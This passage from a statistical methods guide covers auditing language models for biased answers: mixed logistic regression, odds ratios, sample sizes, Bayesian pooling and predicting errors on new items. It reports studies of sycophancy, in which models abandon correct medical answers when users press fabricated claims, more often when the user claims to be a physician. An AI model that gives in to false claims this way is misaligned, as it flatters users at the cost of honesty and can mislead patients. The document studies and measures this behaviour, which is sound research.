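Whoever assigns topics or ratings should not see the model's answers. Ratings also need a reliability check, because noise in a rating usually makes a real effect look smaller. In *AMEL*, a study of whether earlier verdicts in a conversation change a model's next one, Temkit (2026) had five outside raters label 63 items as clearly positive, ambiguous or clearly negative. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 for meals and 0.62 for forum comments, but only 0.28 for computer code.

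Language models can do much of the rating. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, each on a scale from 0 to "5 or more". On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the demand.

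Difficulty for people can be a poor guide to difficulty for models. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty from the results. On GPQA Diamond, questions that their writers had labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts all had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST points out that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success on maths and coding problems from models' internal activity before they answered. The difficulty encoded in that activity was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgements.

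The auditor can instead measure an item's difficulty by how often *other* models fail it. Using the audited model's own answers would be circular, since an item would count as difficult because that model got it wrong.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should fix the list of characteristics to test, how to code each one, and which direction of effect to expect. The auditor can explore other characteristics later, as long as the report labels them as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, corrects its primary tests for multiple comparisons and reports the uncorrected p-values of the others as exploratory.

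### The logistic mixed model

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the usual analysis, logistic regression, works with log odds, which can take any value, as in the PowerBench analysis. With two characteristics, the model is

log odds = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × cue

β₀ is the log odds when both characteristics are zero. Auditors often subtract the average from each characteristic, so that zero represents an average dispute. β₂ is the change in log odds for each step up the cue scale, comparing disputes of the same length, and e^β₂ is the corresponding odds ratio.

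If several language models answer each item, their results on that item tend to agree for reasons that the listed characteristics do not capture. A mixed model adds terms for this:

log odds = β₀ + β₁ × lengthᵢ + β₂ × cueᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₘ + *w*ₘ × cueᵢ

- *u*ᵢ is the item intercept. It is positive if item *i* draws more biased answers than its length and cue would suggest.
- *v*ₘ is the model intercept. It is positive if language model *m* is more biased than average on every item.
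- *w*ₘ is the model's own slope. It lets a cue that strongly affects one language model have little effect on another, or the opposite effect.

The β terms are called fixed effects and the others random effects. Software treats each set of random effects as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates their spread. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) describes this kind of model, with a varying intercept and slope, and notes that more levels can be added. An audit with several variants of each story would also need a random intercept for each story. If one language model answers each item once and the items are unrelated, ordinary logistic regression is enough because nothing is repeated.

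Keller and colleagues compared two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were valid, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the table task, results were more consistent when a model repeated a question but varied more from question to question, so item characteristics have more variation to explain there. Their mixed model also gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for accuracy on a wider population of questions, but it required more assumptions.

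### From an odds ratio to percentage points

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions, each with a false claim that a physician had checked. They varied the user's stated role, the amount of fabricated evidence, and whether the system prompt contained the correct answer. The false claim came either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. They ran each question ten times per model in all 48 combinations of these conditions, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

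When users challenged a correct answer, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. The observed rates were 9.0% for physicians and 5.1% for laypeople, a difference of about 4 percentage points, so models gave in about 1.8 times as often to physicians.

Applying the odds ratio directly to the laypeople's rate also gives the wrong answer. A rate of 5.05% has odds of 0.0532. Multiplying these by 2.62 gives odds of 0.139, or a rate of 12.2%, well above the observed 9.0%. This is mainly because the odds ratio from a mixed model compares the two roles for the same question and model, while the observed rates are averages over very different questions.

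Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a biased answer on 80% of disputes and a 52% chance on the rest, for an average of 12%. A cue that doubles the odds on every dispute raises these chances to 3.9% and 68.4%. The average becomes 16.8%, whereas doubling the odds of 12% would give 21.4%. To express an effect in percentage points, the auditor should therefore have the software predict the probability of a biased answer for every dispute with and without the cue, and then compare the two averages.

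Some studies report the share of variation that a characteristic explains, which is different from the size of its effect. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, measured how strongly older language models associate words with men or women, using random effects for sentence templates and for the words. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found almost the same gender gap in both, 0.41 for professions with a balanced workforce and 0.40 for a set of 104 nouns. Gender explained 13% of the variation for the professions and 6% for the nouns, so they called the first effect medium and the second small. The same gap explains less of the variation when scores vary more for other reasons, even though its consequences for users may be the same.

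### False certainty without item intercepts

Suppose the auditor collects five answers to each of the 200 invented disputes and enters all 1,000 into an ordinary logistic regression. Length is the same for all five answers to a dispute, so there are only 200 independent observations for estimating its effect. With the earlier intraclass correlation of 0.57, the design effect is 3.3, and the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 1.8. If length had no effect, it would still appear significant about 28% of the time instead of 5%. With 50 answers per dispute, this false positive rate would rise to about 72%.

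An item intercept corrects this by attributing the agreement among an item's answers to the item itself. In *AMEL*, Temkit gave 12 models each of the 63 items in a fresh conversation and after up to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The study scored the change in the model's verdicts for each combination of item, model and history. Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in these scores and models for 2.6%. With about 133 scores per item, even a 6.6% share produces a design effect of 9.7, so the 8,387 scores contain about as much information as 870 independent ones.

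For content moderation, the effect of history was highly significant when Temkit treated the scores as independent (p < 10⁻⁷ after correction), but resampling whole items gave an interval from −0.23 to 0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero. The direction of the average shift is also unclear, because a negative score after mostly "no" verdicts means fewer "no" answers by Temkit's formula, but Temkit interprets it as more.

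Differences between items usually matter more than in *AMEL*, because most studies analyse verdicts rather than changes from a baseline. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that accept images, item intercepts accounted for about 45% of the variance on the log-odds scale for models' reasoning and 46% for their final answers. The paper cites this as its reason for not using ordinary logistic regression.

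If the characteristic instead varies *within* an item, as the user's role did in the medical study, differences between questions largely cancel out, as they do in matched pairs. Omitting the item intercept then tends to make the interval too wide. But the analysis by Ping and colleagues assumes that each role has the same effect on all questions and models, so its intervals are probably too narrow for claims about new questions or models.

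### How many items a regression needs

Suppose half of the 200 disputes in the invented audit contain a misleading cue that doubles the odds of a biased answer. With an overall rate of 12%, the rates would be about 8.4% without the cue and 15.6% with it. The audit has only about a 34% chance of detecting this difference. Asking the model about each dispute 50 times would produce 10,000 answers but raise that chance to only about 54%. With one answer per dispute, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 650 disputes.

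That calculation covers a single characteristic. With several, a common rule requires at least ten events per predictor, where an event is an item with the rarer outcome. The rule comes largely from simulations by Peduzzi and colleagues (1996), in which logistic regression gave unreliable coefficients and intervals with fewer than ten events per predictor. The 24 biased answers in the invented audit would allow two predictors. Each coefficient counts as a predictor, so a topic variable with ten categories uses nine. Characteristics that the auditor tried and then dropped also count.

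Later simulations did not support such a sharp limit. Vittinghoff and McCulloch found in 2007 that serious problems were uncommon with five to nine events per predictor, but sometimes occurred with more than ten. In 2016 van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the number ten had no sound rationale. Results depended on other features of the data, and the earlier simulations disagreed partly because they handled *separation* differently. Separation occurs when a characteristic perfectly predicts the outcome in the sample. For example, if the model gave no biased answers to disputes about pets, the estimated coefficient for pets would go to minus infinity. A penalty on large coefficients, such as the one David Firth proposed in 1993, keeps the estimate finite.

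A method that Riley and colleagues published in 2019 replaces the fixed rule with a calculation. It finds the sample size at which overfitting, the fitting of chance patterns, would require the coefficients to be shrunk by no more than 10%:

*n* = *P*/((*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*))

*P* is the number of coefficients, *S* is 0.9, and *R*² measures how much the characteristics explain. For yes/no outcomes, the maximum *R*² is below 1, and at a rate of 12% it is 0.52. If the auditor expects the characteristics to explain 15% of that maximum, a common cautious assumption, *R*² is 0.078 and each coefficient needs about 110 items. The invented audit would then support one predictor but have slightly too few items for two. If the characteristics explained half of the maximum, each coefficient would need about 30 items, and the audit could support six.

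Riley's method is for models that predict outcomes. Simulation is more flexible for planning a test of one effect in a mixed model. The auditor assumes values for the effect and for the spread of the item and model intercepts, generates a thousand artificial audits, analyses each one, and counts how many detect the effect.

### A Bayesian version

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a Bayesian form of the mixed model, with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model groups repeats within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and each level has its own intercepts. As in the earlier Bayesian model for clustered items, the user supplies prior distributions. The software can also compare statistical models that include different characteristics by estimating how well each would predict new data.

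The main benefit comes from partial pooling, the same kind of shrinkage the beta-binomial model applied to single items. Suppose the invented audit has 20 disputes about housing and five of them draw biased answers, an observed rate of 25% with a standard error of about 7 points. If true rates typically differ between topics by 5 points, partial pooling lowers the estimate to about 16%, most of the way to the overall rate of 12%. The estimate for a topic with 200 disputes would move much less. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach especially when each evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, though the choice of prior matters a great deal with so little data.

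Their claim that fitting all the parameters in one model removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons needs qualifying. Partial pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme estimates toward the mean, but it does not guarantee a particular error rate or protect an auditor who fits many models and reports one. Their suggestion to read overlapping intervals as evidence that two values are equivalent also needs qualifying, because sparse data can produce wide intervals that overlap completely. It is better to check whether the interval for the difference lies within a tolerated range, as in the reversed fairness test.

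### Correlated characteristics and long searches

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested several characteristics on 200 Dutch word puzzles, in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. They measured each characteristic once per puzzle and correlated it with average accuracy over 27 model conditions, and also with the success of three human answers.

| Characteristic | Correlation with model accuracy | Correlation with human success |
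|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the answer in Dutch news | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Number of entries on the answer's Wikipedia disambiguation page | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Average page views of the three Wikipedia entries | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Average clue length | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Length of the answer | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Number of clues containing a name | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Familiar answers were easier for both models and people, while the other characteristics mattered little. Puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models, whereas the writers' labels in the NIST study were not related to model difficulty. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that no human answered correctly. The correlation for page views may be weaker partly because van Noord and Voors removed pages with fewer than 3,000 views a month, so the puzzles cover only part of the range of familiarity.

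Because the study tested each characteristic separately, it cannot show which ones matter on their own. For example, a common word probably also has more entries on its disambiguation page. A regression that includes both characteristics estimates the effect of each with the other held constant, but less precisely. If two characteristics have a correlation of *r*, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.9, the standard errors are 2.3 times as large. The auditor can combine the two into one measure, choose one in advance, or write items that remove the correlation, such as short disputes with complicated facts.

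Testing many characteristics also produces false findings, as comparing many groups does. In the puzzle study, the frequency of the words in the clues correlated at 0.17 with the accuracy of proprietary models (p = 0.015). This correlation would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's eight characteristics, which lowers the threshold to 0.006. The correlations for the three familiarity measures would still be significant, since their p-values for average accuracy over all models were below 0.001.

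### Effects that reverse between models

Like the direction of disagreement, the effect of a characteristic can be opposite in different models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found examples in the results of 1,348 open leaderboard models on 5,761 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. One task asks whether a person in a chain of statements is telling the truth. BgGPT answered all 122 questions correctly where the right answer was "yes", and none of the 128 where it was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. A regression with one common slope for "the correct answer is yes" would average the opposite effects in these two models to nearly zero.

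Luo and colleagues did not have to name this characteristic in advance. Their latent-space model places every language model and every item on a map and estimates

log odds of a correct answer = θₘ + βᵢ − distance between model *m* and item *i*

Here θₘ is the language model's overall performance and βᵢ is the item's easiness. Items end up near each other if they suit the same language models. The researchers found that neighbouring items within a task often shared the same correct answer.

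They then gave each language model a separate effect for each correct answer, much like the slopes *w*ₘ. The total scores of a version of Phi-3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 questions, yet on 2,158 questions one model was right and the other wrong. When the answer effects were left out of the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

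Such an adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared scoring by option label, such as "B", with scoring by the text of the option. Adjusting for label effects lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. If labels distort a test, it seems safer to change the test than to correct the scores statistically.

Effects also vary between models in the medical study. The rates that Ping and colleagues report imply that claiming to be a physician instead of a layperson multiplied the odds of giving in by about 1.2 for Mistral-Small-24B and 6.1 for Qwen3-235B. Citing one fabricated source when challenging an answer made four of the models less likely to give in, but raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate of giving in from 7.9% to 12.6%. In *AMEL*, the small model Qwen3 4B shifted significantly in the opposite direction from the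 rest.

An auditor should therefore report how much the slopes vary as well as their average. If the average slope for a cue is 0.5 and the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the cue has the opposite effect in about 16% of models. Estimating that standard deviation precisely takes many models. With only five models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if each model's slope is known exactly.

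The same imprecision affects a headline result of the medical study, that giving in varies more between questions than between models. For false claims in the first message, a question one standard deviation above average had 67 times the average odds of giving in, compared with 3.2 times for a model one standard deviation above average. That gap is too large to result from testing only five models. For later challenges, the figures were 16 and 5.6, and five models are too few to be sure that questions vary more than models.

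### From association to cause

Topic strongly predicted errors in the medical study. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials with questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other four categories. But there were only 45 such questions, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Many have numerical answers, and a false number may be harder to recognise than a false treatment. Lack of knowledge explains at most part of this, because the rate was still 13.7% when the correct answer was in the system prompt.

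The auditor can test a possible cause by writing matched versions of an item. To separate the effect of topic from that of numbers, the auditor could write two false claims about each disease, one with a wrong number and one without. To test length, the auditor could add irrelevant detail to a short dispute. If the bias rate doesn't change, the model probably gives more biased answers to long disputes for another reason, such as their more complicated facts.

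Ping and colleagues varied the role and the evidence but kept the question and the false claim the same in every condition. The wording that states the role therefore caused the differences between roles, at least for these questions and models. In the mixed model, an appeal to several fabricated sources doubled the odds of giving in when it came with the question (odds ratio 2.04) and halved them when it came after the language model had answered (0.49). Pooling the two situations would have hidden both effects.

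Early and late claims are harder to compare. Models gave in to 7.0% of late challenges and 2.5% of early claims, but the late rate includes only trials in which the model first answered correctly, so part of the difference could reflect which questions and answers remained. According to Ping and colleagues, the earlier SycEval study instead found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

An experiment also measures only the effect of the changed text. Adding "I am a physician" changes the stated role, but real physicians may phrase their questions differently, and models could respond to the phrasing too.

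### Predicting errors on new items

A characteristic can have a statistically significant effect and still be of little use for predicting which items will get biased answers. To test prediction, the auditor fits the regression on some items and applies it to others. A single split of 200 disputes would leave few biased answers in the test portion, so the auditor should instead divide the items into ten parts and predict each part from the other nine. Any selection of characteristics must be repeated in each round using only those nine parts, because otherwise the test items would influence the result.

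Variants of one story must stay in the same part of the data. Otherwise the regression can fit the bias on a particular story and use it to predict the answers to that story's variants in the test items. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test, which shows whether the pattern would hold for kinds of dispute the audit didn't cover.

Accuracy is misleading here, because a rule that never predicts bias is right for 88% of the invented disputes. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tests whether models' ratings of their own performance predict failure, uses AUROC, calibration and the Brier score, which are better measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Predictions are well calibrated if they match observed rates, so about 30% of items with a predicted risk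 of 30% should fail. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, and it reflects both ranking and calibration.

The natural baseline is to predict the average rate for every item. This gives an AUROC of 0.5 and, in the invented audit, a Brier score of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. A regression with a Brier score of 0.095 on held-out disputes would remove only about a tenth of the baseline's error.

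*General Scales* used this kind of test to predict whether 15 models, now superseded, would correctly answer questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, one predictor used the rated demands of each question and two others used the question's text. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, averaged over models with more weight on the accurate ones.

| Held-out items | Rated demands | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
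|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The three methods performed similarly on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the predictor based on word embeddings, which represent the text as numbers, did slightly worse than guessing, apparently because it had learned features of particular benchmarks that did not carry over. The predictor based on rated demands also stayed better calibrated. Its predicted rates differed from the observed rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But its AUROC for the reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

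We cannot tell from accurate predictions alone which characteristics matter. In the same study, six of the demands predicted success about as well as the full set, because many of the demands overlap.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) obtained similar accuracy in mathematics by estimating each model's strengths on specific abilities and using them to predict results on unseen questions. The average AUROC was above 0.81 for held-out questions from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for questions from another one. All the benchmarks covered mathematics, so changing benchmarks was a smaller shift than moving to a new subject.

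Luo and colleagues hid individual results and found that adding the map to a regression that already included tasks and correct answers lowered the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105. But other models' results on the same items were still available, so the test does not show how well the method would predict results on a new item.

Some errors are predictable for one model but not for another. Kim and colleagues had a language model write error detectors, then tested them on held-out coding tasks. The detectors caught 99% of the faulty TypeScript programs from one small model and 4% of those from another. They inspect an answer as the model writes it, so they can stop an error but cannot identify risky tasks beforehand.

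All of these studies predict wrong or invalid answers in general, and errors in one particular direction may be easier or harder to predict. The invented audit could give only a rough estimate of how predictable they are. With 24 biased and 176 unbiased answers, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.82, from barely useful to as good as the best results above.
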